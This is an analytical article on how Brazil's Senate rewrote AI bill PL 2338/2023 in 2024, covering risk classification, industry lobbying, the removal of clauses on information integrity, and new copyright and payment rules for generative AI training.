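# Brazil's AI bill in the Senate in 2024: what became of the jurists' design in PL 2338/2023

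## The jurists' text and its path through the Senate

Projeto de Lei (PL) 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill that sets general rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. A commission of jurists drafted the text at the Senate's request, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it on 3 May 2023. A temporary Senate committee spent most of 2024 rewriting it. Meanwhile, industry groups argued for a lighter law, while artists and digital-rights organisations wanted one that reached further. The Senate approved the rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, which must also approve a bill.

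### The commission and its draft

In early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it, and the Chamber had already passed one of them, PL 21/2020. On 17 February Pacheco created a commission of jurists (CJSUBIA, from its Portuguese name) and asked it to draft a single text that could replace all three. The idea came from Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later led the rewriting of the jurists' work.

Pacheco (2023) recounts the commission's history in the justification attached to *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The commission had eighteen members, mostly specialists in civil and digital law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, presided, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft. The commission heard more than seventy experts, analysed 102 written submissions and had the Senate's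 legislative staff study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. It delivered its final report, with a draft bill, on 6 December 2022.

Five months later Pacheco filed the text as a new bill under his own name, instead of as a replacement for the three older ones. He thanks the jurists for sharing the "final text, which I now present", which suggests he left it unchanged. Further down he describes the bill more loosely, as an initiative based on the commission's conclusions. Neither phrase rules out small changes of wording between December and May. The senators worked from the bill as introduced, so the name "jurists' text" properly belongs to that version.

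### What the jurists proposed

Pacheco presents the scheme as combining risk-based regulation with a rights-based model. Roughly, people's rights depend on how a decision affects them, and a company's duties depend on the risk category of its system.

Arts. 5 to 12 give rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's category. People must be told in advance that they are dealing with an automated system. They may ask for an explanation of a decision, which is due within fifteen days, with one extension of the same length. If a decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, they may also contest it and request human review. Where review is provably impossible, the operator must provide an effective alternative. Art. 11 requires a human to make the final decision when the outcome is hard to reverse or may endanger life. Art. 12 bans discriminatory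 systems, including those whose criteria only look neutral.

Arts. 13 to 18 deal with risk. Before a system is released, its provider (the person or company that develops it) must carry out a preliminary assessment to determine its risk category. Art. 14 prohibits uses of "excessive risk", such as subliminal techniques that push people into harming themselves, or illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state. Under art. 15, the police may run continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only in listed cases, and only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it. Art. 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical applications and border control. The regulator may add to the lists of excessive-risk and high-risk uses, using criteria in art. 18.

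A provider that grades its own system has an incentive to grade it leniently. To counter this, the jurists' text let the authority reclassify a system and penalised assessments that were fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. The classification matters because it determines both the governance duties and the rule on compensation.

Articles 19 to 26 set out the governance duties. All providers and operators must have basic measures for transparency, data management and security. For high-risk systems, they must also keep technical documentation and automatic logs, test for reliability, and ensure that human supervisors can override the system or switch it off. Public bodies must hold a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system. High-risk systems also require an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how the system may affect people's rights and of the measures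 that reduce the danger. A functionally independent team carries out the assessment, updates it throughout the system's life with some public participation, and publishes the conclusions, except for trade secrets.

Arts. 27 to 29 cover civil liability. If a high-risk or excessive-risk system causes damage, the provider or operator is liable regardless of fault, in proportion to its part in the damage. For other systems, the provider or operator is presumed to be at fault and has to prove otherwise. The Consumer Protection Code also continues to apply in consumer cases.

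Under arts. 32 to 35, the executive branch would designate one central authority to enforce these rules. Regulators of particular sectors, such as telecommunications, would keep their powers and coordinate with it. Art. 36 caps fines at R$50 million per infraction or, for a private company, at that amount or 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil in the previous year, whichever is lower. A group with a turnover of R$1 billion therefore risks at most R$20 million, and the R$50 million cap applies from a turnover of R$2.5 billion upwards. That is a modest sum for the largest technology companies, which would probably worry more about the authority's power to suspend a system temporarily or permanently.

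The jurists wrote little about general-purpose and generative AI, which soon dominated the debate. General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many tasks, appears once, in a paragraph of art. 13 on the preliminary assessment. The draft has no specific rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. ChatGPT had been public for six days when the commission handed in its report. Art. 42, on copyright, allowed text and data mining under certain conditions, an approach that artists later opposed.

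### The temporary committee and its substitutes

In August 2023 the Senate set up the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA) to examine the bill and others on the same subject. Carlos Viana of the Podemos party chaired it. Gomes became rapporteur on 23 August, responsible for recommending what the Senate should do with the bill and every proposed amendment. He belonged to the PL, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so an opposition senator was in charge of the text of a bill that the government wanted passed.

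The rapporteur used a substitute, a complete new text that replaces the bill. It is formally an amendment and is numbered like any other. The rapporteur works the amendments he accepts into it, in whole or in part, and recommends approving the bill "in the form of the substitute". If the substitute is approved, the original wording and the other bills examined with it lapse. This procedure matters for tracing the jurists' design because senators vote on the whole package, and a single clause gets its own vote only if someone requests a *destaque*, a separate vote on one passage or amendment.

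The official chronology, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows a slow start. The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, the first with five of the jurists. On 28 November Senator Marcos Pontes, a former minister and a party colleague of Gomes, filed a rival substitute, which became Amendment 1. The Senate never voted on it separately, but each of Gomes's formal reports recommended accepting it in part, so some of it went into the text that passed.

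Gomes released a preliminary text on 24 April 2024. The chronology does not mention it, and the entry for that day's committee meeting lists only incoming correspondence. He issued a first formal report on 7 June and a new one on 18 June, which he read out in committee. Senators then asked for time to study the file, and the committee agreed to hold more hearings. It held three, on 1, 2 and 3 July, and on 4 July Gomes read a further version as a supplement to his report.

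The committee was due to vote on 9 July. Marcos Rogério, a PL senator, had filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and Izalci Lucas, of the same party, wanted to wait until after the winter recess because he feared for innovative companies. Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the meeting, records Viana announcing that the committee would not vote that day and that "there is no hurry". He accused some of the critics of exploiting public ignorance for attention on social media, but he also explained the delay by saying that a text that was too controversial would pass neither the plenary nor the Chamber. Apart from a hearing on self-regulation on 4 September, the committee did not meet again on the bill until late November.

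At the committee's meeting on 28 November, Gomes summarized its work before presenting his next version. Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records his figures: 470 days since the committee began, one preliminary text, four reports, five extensions of the committee's term and 149 amendments. He also mentioned more than 2,000 pages of public contributions. The four reports correspond to the versions of 7 June, 18 June, 4 July and 28 November.

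The count was soon out of date. Viana accepted amendments until 2 December, and by the following day senators had filed another 49, a quarter of all those the committee received. Gomes submitted a revised version on 3 December, the committee postponed its meeting, and he submitted a final one on 5 December. The committee had now received three new texts in eight days, after more than four months without one. The final substitute, Amendment 199, took in 27 of the earlier amendments fully and another 57 in part, according to Senado Federal's chronology. What changed between versions, and at whose request, varies by clause.

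### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The committee approved the substitute by symbolic vote on 5 December, in a meeting that lasted 78 minutes. In a symbolic vote, the chair asks those who agree to remain as they are, then declares the result without recording or counting votes. According to Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana justified the method by citing the consensus in the room.

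The newspaper Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had removed some passages from the text to reach that consensus, as part of a deal between government and opposition. The main dispute was over information integrity, a contested term for the reliability and accuracy of information in public debate. Several senators praised the report but said they would reopen particular points in the full Senate. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, named two amendments he wanted to discuss again there. Marcos Rogério, who had written both, said he was ready for that debate.

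The committee also asked for urgency, a procedure that brings a bill to the plenary ahead of the ordinary timetable. The plenary granted it the same day but did not take up the bill. Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reports that this was because senators wanted more time to read the text.

By 10 December senators had filed 45 further amendments. Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his own, and Gomes, now rapporteur for the plenary too, recommended rejecting the remaining 31. The PL, the governing Workers' Party (PT) and the Progressistas had each requested a separate vote on one amendment. These requests were no longer pending when the plenary made its decision, so the contest senators had promised five days earlier never came to a vote. The plenary adopted Amendment 199 with one change, to art. 44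 of the substitute, which Senado Federal records as a wording change.

This vote was also symbolic, so nobody can say by what majority the bill passed. Earlier in the sitting, as Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024) shows, the electronic panel had counted 41 votes in favour, one against and one abstention on the next ambassador to Georgia. For the AI bill, there is only a list of senators whose opposition the Senate noted: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Some press accounts name only three. Congresso em Foco, for example, omits Malta, but the official record includes him and is more authoritative. Four is a minimum, since other senators may have opposed the bill without saying so.

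Because the Senate had adopted a substitute, senators had a supplementary round in which to propose changes to the new text. None did, so under the rules the substitute became final without another vote. The Senate archived the seven bills that had accompanied PL 2338, including PL 21/2020. Staff attached the revised text to the file on 19 December, and the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Gomes had told the committee in November that he expected the bill to return to the Senate for another round.

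## The case for a lighter law and what its advocates obtained

By 2024 few critics of PL 2338 opposed having an AI law. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the technology companies and the opposition senators wanted a law that covered fewer systems, required less paperwork and gave regulators less discretion to extend it. They also wanted to remove clauses on online content, which the opposition saw as a threat to free expression. Between July and December they got much of this, though some of what they removed had never been in the jurists' text.

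### The objections

Twenty-four associations from more than ten sectors sent the committee comments on the preliminary text of April 2024 nine days after Gomes released it, under a heading that called for caution and debate (Fórum Empresarial, *Marco Regulatório da IA*, 2024). Business groups made their case most fully at the hearing of 4 September (Senado Federal, *22ª Reunião*, 2024). Marcos Pontes had requested that hearing, where all five guests criticised the bill and nobody was present to answer them.

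Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer, made the most concrete complaint about cost. The version then before the committee required both the developer of a system and any company that used it to carry out a formal preliminary assessment, document it and keep the record for five years. Prado expected nearly all software to contain AI before long, so companies would have to document every program they used and would need a department to do it. He pointed out that Brazil's data protection law also places extra duties on high-risk processing, but lets companies decide how to determine which processing is high-risk.

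The objection is good, but part of it applies to the committee's work, not the jurists'. The jurists' art. 13 required only the provider to do the assessment and set no storage period, so a shop that bought a chatbot would not have had to document an assessment.

CNI's lawyer, Christina Aires, said on behalf of manufacturers that factories already use AI as ordinary software, often in machines that communicate only with other machines and process no personal data. She argued that governance duties would raise costs for such uses without protecting anyone, and that Brazil might lose industry to countries that did not impose them. She also objected to the law covering a system's conception and development as well as its use. CNI's director of innovation had told her that he would have to program with a regulator sitting beside him. Prado likewise argued that the law should not punish developers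 for finding failures in testing, because they want failures to show up before release. Both cited the European Union's AI Act, which exempts development and testing at that stage.

The other large complaint was about discretion in deciding which uses were high-risk. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American association of technology companies, said the criteria for adding high-risk uses were too ambiguous for a company to tell whether its product qualified. She wanted an exception for systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, as in European law. She also wanted to delete the bill's general articles on individual rights, partly because companies might have to collect more personal data to honour them. Aires asked for exhaustive lists, with a preliminary assessment only in doubtful cases. Pontes's Amendment 1 proposed a table that scored probability and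 impact from 1 to 5, which a mixed commission would revise periodically.

Some critics had less at stake commercially. Ronaldo Lemos, director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, had helped create Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil. He thought the Senate had copied Europe's rules on risk without the industrial policy that accompanies them, and compared the result to a football team made up only of defenders. For instance, the government's AI plan promoted AI in health care, while the bill treated much of it as high-risk. The two are compatible, since high-risk uses remain legal, but the extra duties cost money. The federal audit court, TCU, had also warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. Gomes cited this warning in his report, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024).

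### Cuts to the jurists' own design

The high-risk list had begun to shrink before this. In May 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital-rights organisations, joined other groups in asking the committee to restore items that the preliminary text had cut from the jurists' list. On 4 July Gomes made further adjustments so that the strict rules would not apply to whole sectors. Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião* (2024) records that he partly accepted Amendments 105, 114 and 126, which made high-risk classification depend on the likelihood and severity of harm. He also partly accepted Amendment 84, under which only "relevant" material or moral damage would count as a criterion.

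The larger concessions came on 28 November. Gomes turned the preliminary assessment from a legal duty into a good practice, with incentives for companies that carried it out. He attributed the change to Amendment 146, by Mara Gabrilli, which he accepted in part. According to Senado Federal's transcript of that meeting, he argued that a voluntary assessment would encourage companies to manage risks actively instead of just complying with a rule. Gabrilli belonged to the PSD, Pacheco's party, so this concession did not formally come from the opposition.

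It removed an important check, the requirement in the jurists' art. 13 that a provider keep a record of its assessment when it concluded that its system was *not* high-risk. Without that record, a company that wrongly treats its system as harmless may have nothing to show the authority, which has to discover the system some other way.

It is less clear how voluntary the assessment became. Senator Mecias de Jesus of the Republicanos party complained on 2 December that the new text contradicted itself. In *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, he explained that art. 12 made the preliminary assessment optional, while art. 25 still required developers of high-risk systems to submit it with the compulsory impact assessment. The requirement in art. 25 looks like a remnant of the jurists' scheme, since the law firm BMA's summary of the bill as introduced notes that the authority was to receive both documents.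 De Jesus proposed to remove the contradiction in Amendment 171, but Gomes refused, saying that he had already relaxed the rules considerably. If the wording of art. 25 stayed as it was, the assessment remained compulsory for developers who accepted that their systems were high-risk and optional for those who did not, although a check on lenient self-grading is needed mainly for the second group.

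Civil society wanted the assessment to be compulsory again. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Classificação de Riscos* (2025) argues that this would not harm innovation in any way, because the bill already exempts research and testing, and that smaller companies could have a lighter procedure. The exemption answers Aires's worry about a regulator beside the programmer, but it does less to answer Prado's, which was mainly about finished software in everyday use. Requiring the assessment only from providers, as the jurists had done, would have met much of his objection without making it voluntary.

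The exemption the coalition relies on was itself a concession, made on 28 November. Gomes partly accepted Amendments 78, by Marcos Rogério, and 94, by Laércio Oliveira, and widened the exclusion to cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The bill still covers tests in real conditions. European law has the same exemption with the same limit, and Prado had recommended that provision to the committee in September. Art. 1 of the jurists' text contained no exemption for research, so the change narrowed their scope, although most of their duties would have mattered only once a system was ready for release. The same amendments exempted private, non-economic use by individuals, which was a small change because the jurists had already left personal, non-professional users out of their definition of an operator.

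Gomes also dropped large scale as a criterion for high risk. In July he had rejected Amendment 104, by Izalci Lucas, but he now accepted it, explaining that most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy burden. This reason does not fit the jurists' art. 18, which measured scale by the number of people affected, the geographical extent, and the duration and frequency of use. A hospital may use a model trained on an enormous dataset for only a handful of patients. Perhaps the committee had reworded the criterion in the meantime, but Gomes spoke of the "scale of use" elsewhere in the same speech.

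The regulator lost the power to add a use to the list simply because of its reach, but the practical effect was probably modest. Under art. 18 a use had to meet only one of nine criteria to be added, and a system that affects millions of people will often meet another, such as harm to the exercise of rights.

The algorithmic impact assessment remained compulsory for high-risk systems, but in a lighter form. In July Gomes had rejected amendments against public participation in the assessment, its publication and the hiring of outside consultants. He argued that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny to be compatible with a rights-based approach, and that trade secret rules would limit what companies had to disclose. In September Prado again objected to publication, arguing that the conclusions could show attackers where a system was weak.

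On 5 December Gomes announced that he had partly accepted ten amendments to remove "excessive requirements" from the assessment. Senado Federal's transcript of that meeting does not record which requirements he meant. He presented the announcement as a correction to credit amendments he had accepted earlier but not mentioned, so the cuts probably date from the November text or before. He had rejected five of the ten (63, 65, 66, 87 and 120) in July. The other five are harder to explain, since in July he had described them as dealing with definitions or copyright. He also used Amendment 167, by de Jesus, to require regulators to consider a system's life cycle when they set detailed rules for the assessment.

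### Cuts to the committee's additions

In one of the November concessions, Gomes removed the required compliance officer, or *encarregado*, so that companies would keep their discretion over internal governance. He did so by accepting Amendments 67, 74, 80 and 99 from Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. This probably did not change the jurists' design. The definitions in Art. 4 of their text do not mention such an officer, which suggests that the committee had added the post.

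The dispute over internet platforms was about text the committee itself had written. None of the fourteen high-risk uses in the jurists' art. 17 deals with online content. The committee had added an item on systems that internet providers use to automatically produce, curate, recommend and distribute content on a large scale. In July Gomes limited it to systems that could pose relevant risks to the law's foundations. He had also added a criterion to art. 15 that let regulators classify further uses as high-risk because of dangers to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Art. 31 linked generative AI to information integrity, free expression and access to information.

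Gomes removed all of this on 5 December. He cut the internet item by accepting Amendments 165, by de Jesus, and 183, by Izalci Lucas, and part of Amendment 153, by Marcos Rogério. (The official lists differ from his explanation, recording 165 as accepted only in part and 183 as accepted both in full and in part.) He now found the item too generic and feared that its imprecision would affect sectors tied to fundamental rights. He also deleted the criterion in art. 15 and all of art. 31 in response to Amendment 153. He said the bill could never serve to restrict free expression. He took a new art. 77 from Amendment 157, also by Marcos Rogério, meant to prevent interpretations of the law that would limit that freedom.

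Marcos Rogério explained his objection at the same meeting. He argued that integrity is a relative concept and asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable, precise or consistent. He feared the government would acquire a "ministry of truth".

Humberto Costa of the PT called the disagreement artificial. He said the bill was about the companies that build AI systems, not about fake news or the people who spread it. In his view, someone who pays for a system and asks it for an article should be able to rely on the information it provides. Randolfe Rodrigues was more worried about deepfakes and deliberate manipulation. He wanted to reopen amendments 153 and 157 in the plenary.

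The two sides were partly talking about different clauses. Costa's argument is a reasonable defence of art. 31, which dealt with generative AI, but not of the internet item, because platforms spread content by recommending and distributing it. Marcos Rogério's question is strongest against the criterion in art. 15, which would have let officials extend the law based on their own view of information integrity. It is weaker against the internet item, because high-risk status does not in itself let an official rule on whether a particular post is true. A narrower item, without the open criterion, might have met his concern, but Gomes also refused Amendments 177 and 179, which would have kept or altered the item instead of deleting it.

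The senators disagreed about what was left. Randolfe praised Gomes for including information integrity as a principle, while Marcos Rogério quoted a passage on that principle and said it had been removed. Gomes's list of deletions fits Randolfe's account better, because it includes the internet item, the criterion and art. 31 but no general principle. Gomes also rejected Amendment 154, on a similar subject, to keep part of the rule on reporting serious incidents. The jurists' older criterion on harm to rights and freedoms was broad enough to cover some platform systems without mentioning information integrity.

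### What industry did not get

The most important request Gomes refused was CNI's call for an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. When he rejected Amendments 166, 170 and 186 on 5 December, he insisted that the list had to remain open so that regulators could respond to new situations. He also argued that if the law fixed the list, companies with equally dangerous but unlisted uses would escape the duties their rivals had to meet, and Brazilian industry itself could suffer. He made a concession on regulators' discretion by accepting part of Amendment 172, by de Jesus, which strengthened their duty to give reasons when they add a use.

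Gomes also refused to put employers' confederations, such as CNI, on the SIA, the new network of regulators, because its role was to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors. He rejected Amendment 174, which would have widened the exemptions again, because he considered the research exemption broad enough. Amendments 175, 181 and 196 would have disregarded a change of purpose alone when deciding who is responsible for a modified system. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can change the level of risk by itself. A chatbot that starts to screen job applicants is one example. He also rejected four amendments that would have limited the duties for general-purpose and generative AI. The chapter on individual rights stayed in amended form, although Lang had wanted its main articles removed.

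### How much was due to pressure

The best evidence that pressure worked is that Gomes changed his mind about five amendments. On 4 July he rejected Amendments 67, 74, 78, 80 and 104, most of them on the ground that the bill's scope and definitions had to stay broad enough to protect rights. By 28 November he had accepted all five in whole or in part. Between those dates, the July vote was postponed, and at the September hearing Aires welcomed the pause and described a round of technical meetings that CNI was holding with its sectors. Two of the demands from that hearing, on the preliminary assessment and on testing, appeared in the November text.

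The amendments also clustered by topic, with three or four separate proposals each on the internet item, the risk categories, the assessments and the rules for modified systems. One would expect this if senators were working from shared suggestions, but colleagues with similar views can coordinate without a lobby's help, and the numbers alone are not enough to establish who wrote the wording.

Gomes had complained in July about people who negotiated a point, obtained it and then carried on as if nothing had been settled. He spoke of delay and even a boycott, but named no one. In December, Brasil de Fato listed CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) called the moves by powerful industrial sectors extremely worrying. The organisation still supported the November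 text, which already contained the voluntary assessment, though it regretted the text's setbacks for workers.

The postponement of 3 December is less easily explained by lobbying. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação da inteligência* reports that senators from both the opposition and the government had questioned two points, and that Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to respond. Two days later he thanked the organisations that had supported his work and the published text. They included CNI, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the banking federation Febraban, but also the cultural sector and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He said CNI had indicated its "convergence" with the text. These thanks show who was involved and are weak evidence of who prevailed, but they make it hard to describe the result as something industry imposed on everyone else.

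Organised business pressure was probably decisive, or close to it, for the assessments and the exemption for testing. Its role is less clear for the internet clauses, because Marcos Rogério had political reasons of his own to want them out, regardless of what Google and Meta were asking for. He connected them with the Supreme Court's review of the Marco Civil, then under way, and with his party's wider fight over the regulation of social media.

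## The case for covering generative AI and paying creators

Industry mostly asked the committee to cut rules from the bill, while artists, publishers and news organisations asked it to add rules for generative AI and make companies pay for the works they use to train models. The jurists' draft had only one paragraph on general-purpose systems, and its one article on copyright made it easier to use works without paying.

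### What the jurists wrote

Art. 13 requires providers of general-purpose systems to include in their preliminary assessment "the purposes or applications indicated", with a reference to the high-risk list in art. 17. The wording doesn't specify who indicates them. If the phrase means the uses a provider advertises, a company selling a chatbot for writing letters would not have to consider schools that use it to grade pupils.

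The jurists' text addresses copyright through its provisions on text and data mining. Art. 4 of the text, which the Senado Federal published with its justification, defines mining as the extraction and analysis of large quantities of data, or of partial or complete passages of text, to produce information for developing or using AI. Read literally, this definition covers the training of a generative model.

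Art. 42 allows research organisations, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to mine text and data without infringing copyright, on four conditions. The aim must not be simply to reproduce, display or spread the work. The use must not exceed what its purpose requires, unjustifiably harm the rights holders' economic interests, or compete with the normal exploitation of the work. The institution must also keep any copies secure and only for as long as it needs them.

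The second paragraph of art. 42 is much broader. It extends the permission to "other analytical activities" in AI systems, without limiting who may carry them out or excluding commercial purposes. The user must have had legitimate access to the works, must not communicate them to the public and must meet the same conditions. Art. 42 gives rights holders no payment, no say in whether their work is used and no way to find out that a developer has used it. According to the justification, data should be a common good and circulate for training machines, though without loss to rights holders. The jurists placed the article among their measures to encourage innovation.

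### Rules for general-purpose and generative AI

There was little time to comment on the preliminary text of April 2024. ITS Rio finished its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) two weeks later and said it covered only a few points because of the short deadline. By June the committee's text had a full section on generative AI. Gomes (2024) explained in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* that he wanted to bring the bill into line with international rules. He was also worried about synthetic images and videos realistic enough to defeat identity checks, ruin reputations or affect elections.

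Under the June definitions, a general-purpose system is based on a model trained on large-scale data and can perform tasks it wasn't specifically developed for. Generative AI includes systems that create or significantly modify content. A modern chatbot fits both definitions, while a program that only draws logos is generative but not general-purpose.

Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer had to show through testing that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, such as those to fundamental rights, the environment and the democratic process. Independent experts had to take part, and the developer had to document any risks it could not remove. It could use only lawfully collected data, which meant complying with data protection law and the bill's chapter on copyright. It also had to design the model for adequate performance, predictability and security, limit its energy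 use and run a quality management system.

The developer also had to write technical documentation and clear instructions so that developers building on the model could meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to the authority for ten years. If it offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model, it had to cooperate with those companies on reducing risks for as long as the service ran. The preliminary assessment now had to cover "reasonably expected" uses, which closed the gap in the jurists' art. 13.

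In June these duties applied to every general-purpose model, including free and open-source ones, although the authority could simplify them. By December they applied only to systems with systemic risk. Broadly, this is the danger that a powerful or widely used system will cause harm across society and not only in a single use. The jurists had already listed preventing systemic risks among their principles, and the June criteria for high-risk uses gave threats to cybersecurity, elections and vulnerable groups as examples of systemic harm.

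Three amendments by Senator Alessandro Vieira also shaped the final version. Amendment 14 extended the general-purpose duties, by then in art. 30, to generative systems. In June, the main article had named only general-purpose models, although the heading above it mentioned both. Amendments 15 and 16 led Gomes to spell out the abbreviation "API" and to require documentation that lets developers, distributors and companies using a system understand how it works. This widened the documentation's intended audience, since its stated purpose in June was to help later developers comply. Senado Federal's transcript of 28 November lists Amendments 15 and 16 as accepted in full and omits 14. Gomes corrected this a week later, adding 14 and recording the other two as accepted in part.

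Gomes refused four amendments against these duties (163, 164, 184 and 198). He said the text already made clear that the duties covered systems with systemic risk, according to Senado Federal's transcript of 5 December. That threshold had freed many developers from the duties, so the refusal was less of a defeat for industry than it looks.

The threshold disadvantages companies that build on smaller models. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on a model without systemic risk, the firm must document and test the tool because it is high-risk, but art. 30 does not require the model's developer to supply documentation. The firm may have to obtain the information by contract, which is harder for a start-up than for a bank.

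Labelling rules apply regardless of systemic risk. The June text required any system that generates synthetic content to include an identifier showing the content's origin or how it had been changed. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed this requirement in Amendment 4. The article was in the section on high-risk systems, but Gomes described it as applying to all synthetic content. In the Senate text, the labelling rules are in arts. 19 and 20. Art. 31, a separate article on generative AI and information integrity, was deleted in December.

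### The creators' campaign

On 8 April 2024, before Gomes had released a draft, organisations from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to the senators. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record producers' association, published the letter. The association's president, Paulo Rosa, signed it with Sydney Sanches, president of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB).

They argued that using protected works normally requires a licence, but that developers of generative AI routinely copied them on a massive scale without asking. Because a model's output differs from the works it was trained on, rights holders often cannot tell which works were used, so their rights are hard to enforce. They accused technology giants of threatening to hijack Brazil's cultural heritage and give nothing back. The letter gives no figures for creators' losses, so it is stronger as an argument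 about who should decide than as evidence of financial harm.

The organisations asked for consent, control and payment. They wanted developers to obtain prior authorisation and disclose how they train their systems. They opposed any exception for commercial training and wanted any other exception to pass the three-step test, a rule in international treaties that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the rights holder. They also wanted the law to deny copyright protection to AI-generated content, make developers liable regardless of fault and place the burden of proof on developers.

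In an August article, Rosa (2024) stressed the difference in bargaining power between AI companies and the cultural sector. He wrote that venture capital and platforms such as Google and Microsoft backed the leading AI companies, while the cultural sector had only regulation to protect it.

By December the campaign had the support of some of Brazil's best-known artists. In the committee on 5 December, Randolfe Rodrigues presented a letter supporting Gomes's report and read out a long list of signatories, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque, Milton Nascimento, Marisa Monte and the actress Fernanda Torres. He said they supported the report above all because it protected copyright, which the constitution guarantees. A group of artists followed the plenary vote five days later. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) quotes a woman who said that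 many digital artists were losing their jobs to AI and that the text secured only the minimum.

Humberto Costa made an economic argument in the committee, saying that every industry has to obtain its raw material, as metalworks need iron, and that AI's raw material is information and creative work. The comparison is only partly right, because a steelworks uses up its iron, while a song remains available after a model has been trained on it. Creators instead lose income when developers use their songs without buying licences they would otherwise have bought, or when generated songs replace the originals.

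### The copyright articles

Gomes reversed the jurists' copyright rules, although his June report listed them among the parts of their scheme that he had kept. He kept an exception for research and cultural institutions but limited it to non-commercial purposes, and he dropped the paragraph on other analytical activities. He also added disclosure requirements, a right to refuse and payment for creators.

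The Senate text sets out its copyright rules in arts. 62 to 66. IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), which the institute wrote because the Chamber might delete these rules, describes them as covering mining, training, testing, validation and application. The obligation to pay applies to any AI agent that uses protected content, with no systemic-risk threshold.

Article 62 of the June version required both the developer of a system and the company using it to disclose which protected works they had used in training, in a form that later regulation would specify. The other rights depend on this disclosure, because rights holders cannot refuse a use or ask for payment if they do not know about it.

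Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* summarises the conditions for the exceptions in art. 63: lawful access, no commercial purpose, no aim of mainly reproducing the work, no more use than the purpose requires, and no unjustified harm to the rights holder. The June text covered research, educational and news organisations, museums, archives and libraries, but excluded institutions tied to a for-profit company that supplies or operates AI. Without that exclusion, a company could have paid an affiliated laboratory to assemble a dataset under the exception and then trained its own model on it.

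*Refusal (art. 64).* Where no exception applies, rights holders may prohibit the use of their works. Creators had wanted developers to have to ask permission first. Letting developers use a work unless its owner objects is a large concession to them. The June version also made it an infringement of competition law for an AI company to punish rights holders for using their rights, for instance by harming them in an unrelated service. That rule would have been most useful to newspapers that depend on a search engine owned by an AI developer. It had its own article in June, but none of the Senate text's five copyright articles is devoted to it.

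Art. 65 puts the duty to pay rights holders directly on the AI company that uses their protected content in mining, training or development. BMA notes that payment is due for commercial use even without prior authorisation, which departs from the logic of the copyright law. In June the amount was to be set through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that the authority for the sector would run. The sandbox had to let rights holders negotiate individually or collectively, and the calculation had to take account of the AI company's economic power, how much it used the works and how far its output competed with them. Foreign rights holders living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent protection.

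Article 66, in the June wording, requires AI systems that use images, audio or video identifying a person to respect the personality rights in the Civil Code. This mostly confirms existing law.

### A music catalogue under both texts

Suppose a Brazilian record company owns 10,000 recordings, and a developer trains a model on all of them to write songs for paying customers.

The developer is not a library or a research body, so under the jurists' text it has to rely on the second paragraph of art. 42. It can argue that it had lawful access, that it only extracted patterns and that it never played the recordings to anyone. The record company can reply that writing songs is not an "analytical activity" and that the new songs compete with its catalogue. If a court accepts the developer's argument, the record company gets nothing; otherwise, the exception does not apply and the developer needed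 permission from the start. The case may never reach a ruling, though, because art. 42 does not require the developer to disclose what it used.

Under the Senate text, the exception does not apply because the purpose is commercial. The developer has to disclose its use of the catalogue, and the record company can prohibit the use or negotiate a price. If the record company objects only after training, the remedy is less clear, since a developer cannot easily remove one catalogue from a finished model. A singer whose voice the model imitates can rely on personality rights, whatever the record company has agreed.

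The Senate text therefore makes the outcome more predictable, but it also costs the developer more than the jurists' text would if the courts read art. 42 broadly.

### The last amendments and the case against payment

In the final round, Gomes accepted eight amendments on copyright: Amendment 191, by Senator Efraim Filho, in full, and Amendments 151, 159, 162, 185, 187, 192 and 194 in part. His only stated reason for all eight was to balance the interests of the affected sectors without unduly restricting copyright. He did not link any of them to a particular clause.

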